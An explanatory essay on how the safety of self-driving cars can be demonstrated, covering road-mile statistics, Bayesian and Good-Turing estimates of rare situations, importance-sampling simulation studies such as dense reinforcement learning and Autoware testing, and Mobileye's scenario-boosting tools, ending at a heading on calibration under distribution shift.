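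Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answers that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer can justify mass operation before it starts. A large fleet can only show afterwards whether the decision was right. He compares this to aviation, where regulators can see in hindsight that most airliner types had few accidents. But when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it is one of the few that will kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. His answer is convincing for a new design, but less so for a robotaxi company that expands gradually, because each expansion can draw on miles from a smaller fleet.

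Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point with a lemma. If a car has an accident with probability *p* in each hour and testers drive it for 1/*p* hours, the chance of seeing no accident is at least e^−2, or 13.5%, and about 37% when accidents are rare. A test of that length therefore can't reliably distinguish the car from one that never crashes. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 mph. For a car a thousand times safer, a test of 1/*p* hours would cover 30 billion miles.

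These are minimum distances, and 95% confidence requires three times as many miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assume a human rate about three times the official figure that Kalra and Paddock use, so their distances would be even longer if they used the official figure.

They also argue that if the developer changes one line of the planning software, the test has to start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to prove the safety of any car whose software changes regularly. A workable method has to let developers carry over some confidence from the old version.

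### Counting evidence from before the road test

The calculation behind the figure of 275 million miles also uses no evidence about the car from before it drives. In practice, a developer has simulations and test results, and often a separate safety monitor that can stop the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can take such evidence into account.

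*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes beliefs about the accident rate with a gamma distribution. Its two parameters act roughly as counts of earlier accidents and miles. If the developer's other evidence is equivalent to 100 million accident-free miles, 175 million remain to be driven. But a distribution chosen for convenience can contain unjustified assumptions, and a test without accidents provides little data to correct them.

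Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs to state only a confidence, θ, that the car's fatality rate is at or below an engineering goal, *G*, and a lower limit below which no car's rate could fall. Among all the probability curves for that rate that fit these statements, the method uses the one least favourable to the car. If no deaths occur, that curve puts probability θ exactly at *G* and the rest just above *F*, the rate the developer wants to rule out.

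In their example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim to prove is only that it is at least as safe as they are. Suppose θ is 0.9, so the odds that the car meets its goal start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to slightly more than double the odds. Each clean mile raises them a little, because a safe car is more likely to produce one. The distance needed is

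*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (*F* − *G*)

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who is already 95% sure doesn't need any road test. The reduction in road testing therefore depends entirely on whether the developer can justify the starting confidence. Being 90% confident that a new car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a very strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound, but driverless cars have a short history. Strigini, a co-author, acknowledges that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

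With a starting confidence of 90%, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable curve now places the safe car at the lowest possible rate, one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car is unsafe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) also notes that a fatal crash may force the developer to redesign the car, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

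The calculation also assumes that the fatality rate stays constant and that miles are independent. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates by including the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, which is five weeks at Waymo's pace. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal but has only the comparison as evidence for the new one.

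Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in a system's architecture or functions can shift its behaviour so much that earlier evidence no longer represents it. An assessor who accepts this will rarely be 99% sure about a retrained network. Conservative Bayesian inference is still better than starting from zero after every update, because it shows how many miles of driving the developer's confidence can replace, but that confidence has to come from somewhere else.

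### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

A clean record over enough miles puts an upper limit on the combined risk from all situations in the tested conditions, including those the car has never met, without anyone having to list them. The number of rare situations matters when the car isn't yet safe enough and the developer is improving it by fixing failures one at a time.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. One world has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In both, the developer drives a billion miles and perfectly fixes every type it meets.

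| After 1 billion miles | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average sightings of each type | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types seen at least once | 100 | About 995 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 types of surprise, the developer has fixed almost ten times as many types as it would have if there were 100, but the car is only 1% safer. Halving the rate of surprises would take 69 billion miles, or more than 300 years at 4 million miles a week. With 100 types, it would take 69 million miles, or about four months. The developer would see the same number of surprises in the first million miles in either case, so it can't tell from the rate alone how many types there are.

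Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail of rare situations could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the idea to a developer who runs 10 billion miles of simulation based on 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that data. If there are 20 such events, about seven will be missing, and the car will meet one of them about every 14 million miles. The simulation can't reveal the missing events unless someone adds them from another source.

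Koopman and Wagner propose that a developer first do as much testing and careful engineering as is practical, then release the car if its expected safety is acceptable, and use near misses to reduce the remaining uncertainty. This approach is reasonable, but it exposes the first passengers and pedestrians to a risk that nobody can state precisely.

The weak point of the two-worlds example is its assumption that each fix helps with only one type. Suppose instead that each fix covers 100 types, so that a fix for ladders also works for planks, surfboards and 97 other long objects. The 100,000 types then act like 1,000 types that each occur once per billion miles. After a billion miles, the developer has seen 63% of them, and the average distance between surprises has risen to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. The outcome therefore depends on how well the model generalises, and the best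 public evidence on that covers only two fairly easy scenario types.

Koopman left the matter open in his slides, where the title "Heavy Tail Distribution" has a question mark after it. By 2026 he was more definite, writing that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He regards the industry's use of remote assistance as an admission that he is right, but that inference is too strong. Although remote staff show that today's cars still need help, a company would also need them if there were only 100 types of rare situation, until it had fixed all 100.

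### How to tell the two worlds apart

A developer can distinguish the two worlds by counting how often each type of surprise has occurred. The method comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their attempts to break the Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

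where *N* is the number of surprises so far and *N*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. To see why it works, suppose that testers remove one surprise at random from their log and check whether its type still appears in the rest. The type will be missing if it occurred only once, and this happens with probability *N*₁/*N*. The removed surprise is a stand-in for the next one on the road.

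After a billion miles in the 100,000-type world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of types seen only once, so the estimate is 99%. In the 100-type world, almost no type has occurred only once, so the estimate is close to zero. The table also gives the typical estimate at shorter distances.

| Miles driven | Surprises | Estimate with 100 types | Estimate with 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 90% | 99.99% |
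| 100 million | 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 270 million | 270 | 7% | 99.7% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 99% |

After 10 million miles, the two worlds still look much the same, but they are easy to tell apart by 270 million, roughly the distance Waymo's driverless fleet has covered. *N*₁ divided by the miles driven also predicts the rate of surprises that would remain after the developer had fixed every type seen so far. In the 100,000-type world, that rate is 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million, which matches Koopman's figure.

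*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains that the derivation needs no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. That is a major advantage here, because the shape of the tail is in dispute. But the surprises must be a random sample of those the car will meet later. If one storm floods 50 streets in a night, the log gains 50 sightings of one type, and new types look less likely than they are. If the fleet moves to a city with snow, the old log is of little use for predicting what the cars will meet there.

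The answer also depends on what counts as one type. Almost every surprise will be a new type if the tester lists ladders, planks and surfboards separately, but almost none will be if the tester groups them all as "obstacle". For safety purposes, two surprises should count as the same type if fixing one also fixes the other. The developer can check this by retraining on one and testing on the other.

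Good-Turing also estimates only the combined probability of all unseen types of situation. It doesn't estimate how many types there are or how dangerous each one is, so a developer should separately count the surprises that could kill someone.

A single sighting may also be too little to train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions that a machine-learning system has met fewer than a chosen number of times. It applies the method to sensing devices, but the same reasoning applies to cars. In the 100-type world, a billion miles gives about ten examples of each type. If the network needs 20 examples to learn a type, nearly all the surprises still come from types with too few examples, even though the developer has seen every type.

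### Why rarer situations may need disproportionately more data

The two-worlds example assumes that meeting a situation once is enough to fix how the car handles it. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that the rarer a situation is, the more times a network must be trained on it. Their argument is about stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which processes a few examples at a time and adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch.

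Suppose a fraction *p* of the training examples show people carrying ladders. After *T* training steps with one example each, the network has trained on about *pT* such examples. Each one pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to *pT*.

Meanwhile, routine examples add noise, because many of them have several right answers. A driver behind a slow lorry can change lanes or stay put, and the recording shows only one of these choices. Even if the network already knows that both are equally good, each recording still pushes its weights towards the choice that this driver happened to make. The pushes mostly cancel out, but their sum grows in proportion to √*T*, as in a random walk. If the network's input has *d* dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of each push falls in the direction that matters for ladders. The noise there is therefore about √(*T*/*d*),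 and the ratio of signal to noise is

*pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

To learn about ladders reliably, the network needs a ratio of at least about 1, so *T* has to be at least about 1/(*dp*²). This means that a situation that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as much data. If *d* is 1,000 and ladders appear in one example in 10,000, the network needs about 100,000 examples, of which 10 contain ladders. If ladders appear in one example in 100,000, it needs about 10 million, of which 100 contain ladders.

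Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then combine this with a heavy tail. They rank situations from most to least common and assume that the probability of the situation at rank *r* is proportional to *r*^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. Once the network has learned every situation down to rank *r*, its remaining error, ε, is the total probability of all the rarer ones, which is proportional to *r*^(1−β). The probability of the rarest situation learned so far is then proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into *T* ∝ 1/*p*² gives

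ε ∝ *T*^(−(β−1)/(2β))

For comparison, the final column below shows the results without the noise, if the network needed only a fixed number of sightings of each situation. The exponent would then be twice as large.

| β | Exponent (β−1)/(2β) | Data needed to cut the error tenfold | Data needed without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1,000 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10,000 times as much | 100 times as much |
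| 1.25 | 0.10 | 10 billion times as much | 100,000 times as much |

A heavy tail therefore makes learning slow even without the noise, and with the noise the required increase in data is squared.

### How far the derivation applies to real cars

The mathematical analysis covers a very small network with one hidden layer and two possible answers. Of the examples, 90% are of one common type whose label is equally likely to be either answer, while the rare examples always have one correct label. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would do even worse, but they give no proof or training experiment to support this.

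The noise may also fade in the solution they describe, because the neurons that recognise rare examples are switched off whenever a common example appears. Under the usual training rule, a switched-off neuron's weights don't change, so common examples would no longer disturb them. The inverse-square law may then describe only an earlier stage of training, before the neurons have specialised. Developers also commonly make smaller weight adjustments as training goes on, which weakens the noise further.

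Even if the law is right, the developer can change *p*, the situation's share of the training data. If the fleet's triggers increase the share of ladders from one example in a million to one in 10,000, the required number of examples falls by a factor of 10,000. The argument therefore supports choosing data carefully more than it supports giving up on fleets. The extra clips in Zheng and colleagues' experiment helped in this way.

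Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree that developers need "smarter approaches to data". Their article appears on the website of Mobileye, which competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning from large fleets. It ends by pointing readers to Mobileye's own tool for the problem. Readers can check the derivation for themselves, but the choice of examples warrants more caution.

### Checking the exponent

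One of those examples misstates its source. The article cites the Chinchilla law for language models as evidence that real systems learn slowly, and says that error falls as *T*^(−α) with α below 0.1. With α at 0.1, cutting the error by a factor of 100 would take 10^20 times as much data. But in the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data. The smaller figure matches an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.095.

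The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.28, the same reduction takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still far more than any fleet could collect but trillions of times less than 10^20. The next table includes two driving studies and gives the β that each exponent would imply if the formula were correct.

| Exponent reported by | Exponent | Data needed to cut the error 100-fold | Implied β |
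|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, language | 0.095 | About 10^21 times as much | 1.2 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, language | 0.1 | 10^20 times as much | 1.25 |
| Zheng and colleagues, driving | 0.18 | 70 billion times as much | 1.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, language | 0.28 | 14 million times as much | 2.3 |
| Naumann and colleagues, driving | 0.40 | 110,000 times as much | 4.8 |

The comparison is rough. Naumann's and Hoffmann's teams each fitted an error floor, so their exponents apply only to the error above it. Kaplan's team did not, which probably explains part of the gap between the two language papers. All the figures also describe average prediction error, which rare dangers hardly affect. Many mechanisms besides a heavy tail can produce such curves.

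The implied β therefore doesn't measure the tail. The exponents in the table vary too much between studies to support the claim that driving data must be as heavy-tailed as the article's worst case. Even with the most favourable exponent, a developer who plans to collect more of the same data would have to multiply its mileage by 110,000, which no large fleet could easily do.

### What would measure the tail

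*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds a different kind of heavy tail, in the behaviour of human drivers and self-driving cars. In data from Waymo and other sources, a bell curve severely underestimates how often extreme behaviour occurs, and a power law fits better. Simulated drivers based on a bell curve would therefore show extreme behaviour too rarely.

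The result doesn't show which of Koopman's hypothetical worlds matches the real one, because the power law describes how extreme a familiar behaviour gets, while Koopman's argument depends on how many different situations need their own fix. Very hard braking, for example, may be more common than a bell curve predicts and still be one type of surprise, which the developer can fix once.

A fleet operator could measure that number directly. It would log every surprise in driverless operation with its date, place, software version and possible severity. It would group surprises by whether one fix covers them, using a rule set in advance and preferably applied by someone outside the company. It would regularly publish the miles driven and the number of types seen once, twice and more often. Because fixes would remove repeats from the log and make every new surprise look unique, the operator would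 have to count the surprises that one software version encounters before engineers fix them, or replay old recordings on a single unchanged version.

β could also be inferred from how the estimate changes over time. If probabilities follow the ranking that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume, the share of new types falls with mileage *T* as *T*^(−(β−1)/β). When the mileage quadruples, that share halves if β is 2, but falls by only 24% if β is 1.25. An outsider could test each published estimate against the next batch of surprises. If the estimate is 40%, about four of the next ten surprises should be of a type the fleet has never encountered.

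## The case for searching out and simulating rare situations

A fleet can drive for months before it encounters a particular rare situation. In a simulator, a developer can stage that situation in seconds and repeat it with a faster car, a wetter road or a shorter gap. People who favour simulation mostly agree with sceptics of road-mile testing that no fleet can encounter every situation by driving. They conclude that developers should search for rare failures and create variations of the ones they find, instead of waiting for them to happen on the road.

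Staging emergencies doesn't show how often they happen on the road. A car that crashes in a third of staged emergencies might crash on the road once a month or once a century. Simulation can therefore support a safety claim only if testers can convert results from unusually dangerous traffic into crash rates for ordinary traffic.

### Making dangerous cases common, then correcting for it

Rare-event simulation estimates the probability *p* that a random stretch of ordinary driving ends in a failure. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, write it as

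*p* = P(*f*(*X*) ≤ γ)

Here *X* is one simulated run, including the starting positions, speeds and habits of the other drivers. The function *f* measures how safe the run was, for example by its shortest time to collision, and the run counts as a failure if *f*(*X*) is at or below γ.

The plain way to estimate *p*, the probability that a run ends in a failure, is to simulate *N* runs of ordinary traffic and count the failures. The typical relative error of the estimate is √((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)), so reducing it to ε takes about 1/(*p*ε²) runs. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. About 100 of them end in a failure, and the rest add almost no information.

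Importance sampling makes failures more common and then gives each one less weight. Suppose the car crashes in one out of ten runs in which another vehicle cuts in less than 5 metres ahead, and in no other runs. In ordinary traffic, a cut-in this close happens in 1 run in 10,000. The tester changes the simulator so that close cut-ins happen in half of the runs. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the ordinary probability of a close cut-in divided by the new probability, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.

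| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Close cut-ins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimate of *p* | 100/10,000,000 = 0.00001 | 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.00001 |

Both tests give the same answer with about the same precision, but the second needs only 1/5,000 as many runs. However, the tester had to know beforehand that close cut-ins are dangerous for this car. Much of the research in this field is on finding the dangerous conditions automatically.

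O'Kelly and colleagues searched for rare, dangerous situations using the cross-entropy method. The computer simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the traffic towards the conditions in those runs, and repeats. They rebuilt about 2 km of a Californian motorway in a game engine and surrounded the test car with five vehicles whose software imitated drivers in public traffic recordings. For a version of the test car that steered by rendered camera images and lidar, the altered traffic produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as ordinary traffic, mostly by boxing the car in and speeding up the vehicles behind it.

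In O'Kelly and colleagues' experiments, the gain was between 2 and 20 times, far below the 5,000 of the worked example. Their search had to cover about 500 variables instead of one, and they limited how far it could shift them, partly to keep the other drivers realistic. They defined danger by time to collision, measured from the centre of the car. This makes a sideswipe look worse than a rear-end crash, so the search found many sideswipes.

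### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) named the underlying problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The events that matter are so rare that most data contains almost no information about them, which makes it hard to train and test a car.

For training, Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving data, on average, doesn't push the network's weights in any useful direction. Such data then adds only noise, so dropping it leaves the average push unchanged but reduces its variance. If individual pushes are also about as large for ordinary data as for critical data, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical data. If one example in a million is critical, that is at least a millionfold reduction. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua made a similar signal-to-noise argument four years later. Liu and Feng add that the developer needs to train on near misses as well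 as crashes, because near misses show the network which reactions worked.

Importance sampling is harder to use in long scenes with many vehicles, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor for every decision by every vehicle whose behaviour the tester has changed. Eight vehicles that each make ten decisions a second for 20 seconds make 1,600 decisions. If each decision is just 1% more likely in the altered traffic than in ordinary traffic, the weight changes by a factor of about 8 million. A few runs with enormous weights can then outweigh the rest. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few vehicles.

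### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights manageable by changing very few of the surrounding vehicles' decisions. These vehicles behave like ordinary traffic nearly all the time. At selected moments, a selected vehicle may do something dangerous, with a probability set by a neural network. Each unchanged decision multiplies the weight by exactly 1, so only the few changed decisions affect it.

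The network learns when to intervene by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every run ends without a crash and so gives no useful reward. Feng and colleagues discard the moments when no crash is possible within about the next second and join the rest together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing self-driving cars, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping. In one comparison, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the steps did not.

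For the safety test, Feng and colleagues reward the network for reducing the variance of the final estimate, because causing more crashes isn't enough to make the estimate accurate. When they tried a training scheme in which the crash rate kept climbing, the resulting test underestimated how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

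| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues checked the first row with 234 million runs in ordinary traffic and about 3 million in trained traffic. The test car crashed once per 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once per 312 in trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types, the impact speeds and the near misses.

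This is a proper check, which few methods in the field have had, but it is less precise than the number of runs suggests. At one crash in 6.3 million, 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes. The ordinary rate is therefore uncertain by about 27% either way, and the rates for single crash types are based on only a few crashes. Nobody could check the two track figures in this way, because it would take more than 20 million laps in a real car. Both sides of the comparison came from the same simulator, so their agreement shows that the weighting works but not that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

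### What the search found in Autoware

An outside organization can also use these methods to test driving software it didn't write. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for level 4 cars, in a simulated copy of Mcity's test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*).

One evaluation of Autoware began with 14 basic skills, much like a driving examination. For each skill, the researchers generated between 33 and 99 cases, graded by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers, and ran each case three times. Autoware failed a skill if it collided in any run. It passed 6 skills, including following another car, obeying traffic lights and stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and failed the other 8.

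| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into the lane | 71% |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 56% |
| Vehicle entering a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Vehicle turning right into the car's path | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

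The pass mark doesn't show how widely the results at the top and bottom of this table differ. A car can also pass without driving well. When another vehicle cut in, Autoware avoided every collision but overreacted in 81% of runs.

Liu and colleagues then had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps in traffic that occasionally turned dangerous, as in the *Nature* paper. After weighting, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. To check the simulator, they measured how often its simulated human drivers crashed. The rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. The researchers had no real data for checking the traffic's density or speed.

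The laps also exposed faults that the testers hadn't known about. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after hearing from the Michigan team. When aggressive drivers pushed into a roundabout where Autoware had the right of way, it reacted only once they were in its path. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection with a green light because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going. Autoware's manual already listed this last weakness. The first fault is the best evidence here for searching out rare situations, because few people would have thought to write a test case for that exact position.

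The crash rate calls for more caution, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every object. The rate therefore describes how Autoware drives with perfect perception. The researchers also note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. On the real track, a Tesla using its own cameras passed all ten cases they tried, which covered a left-turning vehicle and a child-sized dummy crossing the road. But even if all ten were treated as tests of the same situation, they would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 74%.

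### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's case for searching out rare situations concerns the training data rather than the crash rate. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing traffic. Suppose one scene in a million contains a fallen rider, and a detector misses 60% of these riders. These misses raise its average miss rate by only 0.00006 percentage points, so training that minimises the average error puts almost no weight on correcting them.

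Training on the single worst example would go wrong in another way, because the worst example in a large dataset is often just a labelling mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore look for the worst *scenario* and average the error within it:

min over θ of max over *s* of E[loss of θ on *G*(*s*)]

θ stands for the network's weights, *s* for a named scenario, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and *G*(*s*) for a source of variations on it. E is the average over those variations. A mislabelled picture does little harm under this rule because most variations on it have correct labels, which keeps the average error low. Fallen riders have a high average error because the detector misses them in many variations.

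Mobileye searches for rare situations with Meteor, an AI agent that combines images and text. Meteor starts from a failure and proposes a cause. In one published example, it suggested that the detector scored people too low when their head or legs were hidden. It then searched millions of hours of indexed recordings with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". To test whether the failure is reproducible, Meteor runs the detector on the retrieved pictures and accepts the hypothesis only if the error rate is significantly higher than the detector's average. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians overall, it should miss about 4 in a set of 200, so 30 misses would be convincing evidence. When a hypothesis is accepted, its pictures are added to the training data, and the search begins again with the new network.

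An agent that tries thousands of hypotheses will see some succeed by chance, so a developer should confirm each one on pictures not used in the search, which is easy to arrange. The events that the search leaves out are a harder problem. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) explains that Meteor deliberately ignores "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so odd that they will essentially never recur. This is sensible if most of the danger comes from failures that repeat, but if the tail is as heavy as Koopman fears, the ignored events together carry much of the risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools, but they support this only with examples and don't report how many new scenarios each round still finds.

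Neither article gives error rates from before and after retraining, so Mobileye hasn't shown how much the method helps. The method is well designed, and Zheng and colleagues' experiment with chosen clips suggests it could work.

### Generated sensor data

Even millions of hours of recordings contain too few examples of some scenarios. For these, Mobileye has a second tool, Genario, which generates realistic video of a failure that Meteor has found. It can show the same piece of road debris at night, in snow, in glare, or in another shape further down the lane. World models are networks that learn to predict how a whole scene will develop, and some also generate the camera images. Liu and colleagues name NVIDIA's Cosmos as one way to bring perception into the Michigan test.

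Critics reply that perception errors are much harder to simulate than traffic. A simulated car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared represents a real one well. A generated picture of a pedestrian in rain may look perfect to a person but lack the features that make real rain difficult for a detector, such as a smear on the lens or a weak lidar return. If the detector misses 5% of real pedestrians in rain but only 2% of generated ones, the simulation makes the car look safer than it is. Simulating perception also takes more computing. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulations ran about 15 times slower when the car had to process rendered images.

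Developers can measure this gap for conditions they have already recorded by generating copies of real scenes and comparing the detector's misses on the two sets. But they want generated data mainly for conditions they have hardly recorded, where they can't make this comparison. Generated scenes are therefore safer for training a detector than for proving that it works. Tests on real recordings can reveal that poor generated images didn't help in training, but there may be no other way to discover the error when the test itself is made of poor images.

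None of the work described here compares a self-driving car's simulated crash rate with the same car's crash rate on public roads. On the Michigan track, Liu and colleagues saw crashes like those in the simulation, but the vehicles around the real car were still virtual.

### Failures outside the search

A search can find combinations of events that no person would have listed. The roundabout fault is one example. Feng and colleagues report another, a crash in which three vehicles encircled the test car, although nobody had scripted the manoeuvre. Both are good answers to the simple form of an old objection, that simulation tests only what somebody thought of.

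Simulation can't find things that the simulator doesn't contain. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, each surrounding vehicle chose among 33 actions: a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. No combination of these produces a man with a ladder or a road worker holding a stop sign. Feng and colleagues say their tests cover moving vehicles and road layout but not conditions such as weather and temporary roadworks. Meteor can find a wider range of situations because it searches real recordings, but a camera must have recorded them first.

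Even inside the simulator, a search can miss a whole region of failures without any warning. In the worked example, suppose the car also hits every pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus, which happens in 1 ordinary run in 20,000. The true value of *p* is then 0.00006, six times the earlier figure. But half of the 2,000 altered runs go to close cut-ins, so the pedestrian appears in only about 1 run in 40,000, and there is a 95% chance that she never appears. The tester then reports 0.00001 with an error of about 10%, and no diagnostic shows a problem. In the remaining 5% of cases, she usually appears once, with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.001, 17 times too high. The estimate would be right on average over many such tests, but a developer runs only one.

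Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this kind of hidden underestimate can occur. To avoid it, they estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around every failure, along with some harmless cases, and estimate the probability of everything inside it. The upper limit is guaranteed only if every case more extreme than a failure also fails. This assumption is reasonable for braking, where a shorter gap is always worse, but doubtful for perception, because a detector may detect a pedestrian at 20 metres, miss her at 30 and detect her again at 40.

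DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends the simpler precaution of using part of the test budget on ordinary traffic so that no weight can become very large. In the worked example, half the runs are already ordinary traffic, and the test still misses the pedestrian. The tester needs about 120,000 runs for a 95% chance of encountering her at least once. A simulator can easily do that many, but for an unsuspected failure that happens once in a billion runs, this precaution is no better than plain sampling.

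### When the assumed traffic is wrong

The estimate in the worked example also assumes that close cut-ins happen in 1 run in 10,000. If real drivers cut in three times as often, the true crash rate is three times as high, and extra runs won't reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues concede that their estimates are most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but say the search still finds dangerous cases efficiently when it isn't. This is a fair defence of using simulation to find faults, though the crash rate estimate still depends on an accurate traffic model.

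When better traffic data arrives, the tester can correct an importance-sampling estimate without running new simulations. If the tester replaces 0.0001 with 0.0003 in the weights, the same 100 crashes give an estimate of 3 in 100,000. Behaviour that the recordings don't contain is harder to correct for. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that recordings of human traffic don't show how people behave around a self-driving car. People might cut in more often if they learn that it always yields.

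DNV responds that conditional evidence is still evidence, as long as the tester states the conditions openly enough for others to challenge them. A developer with a fleet can also test the simulator's predictions against results on the road. If the simulator predicts two minor collisions per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week should have about 80 in ten weeks, and a count of 160 would show that the simulator is far too optimistic. Deaths are too rare to check this way, since a fleet with the human death rate would average fewer than one in the same ten weeks. Confidence in a forecast of deaths therefore has to rest on the simulator's record on minor collisions, though deaths and minor collisions may have different causes.

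## Whether confidence can be trusted in unfamiliar conditions

Calibrated scores, like simulated crash rates, depend on how closely the data behind them resembles the real road. Developers calibrate the scores with labelled data from roads, weather and hours that the fleet has already covered. Supporters of calibration expect the scores to remain useful when the car meets fog or enters a new city, while sceptics expect them to fail there, where they are most needed. Researchers call this difference between the data and the road a distribution shift, and several studies from 2026 measure how it affects a detector.

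### Five detectors trained only on clear days

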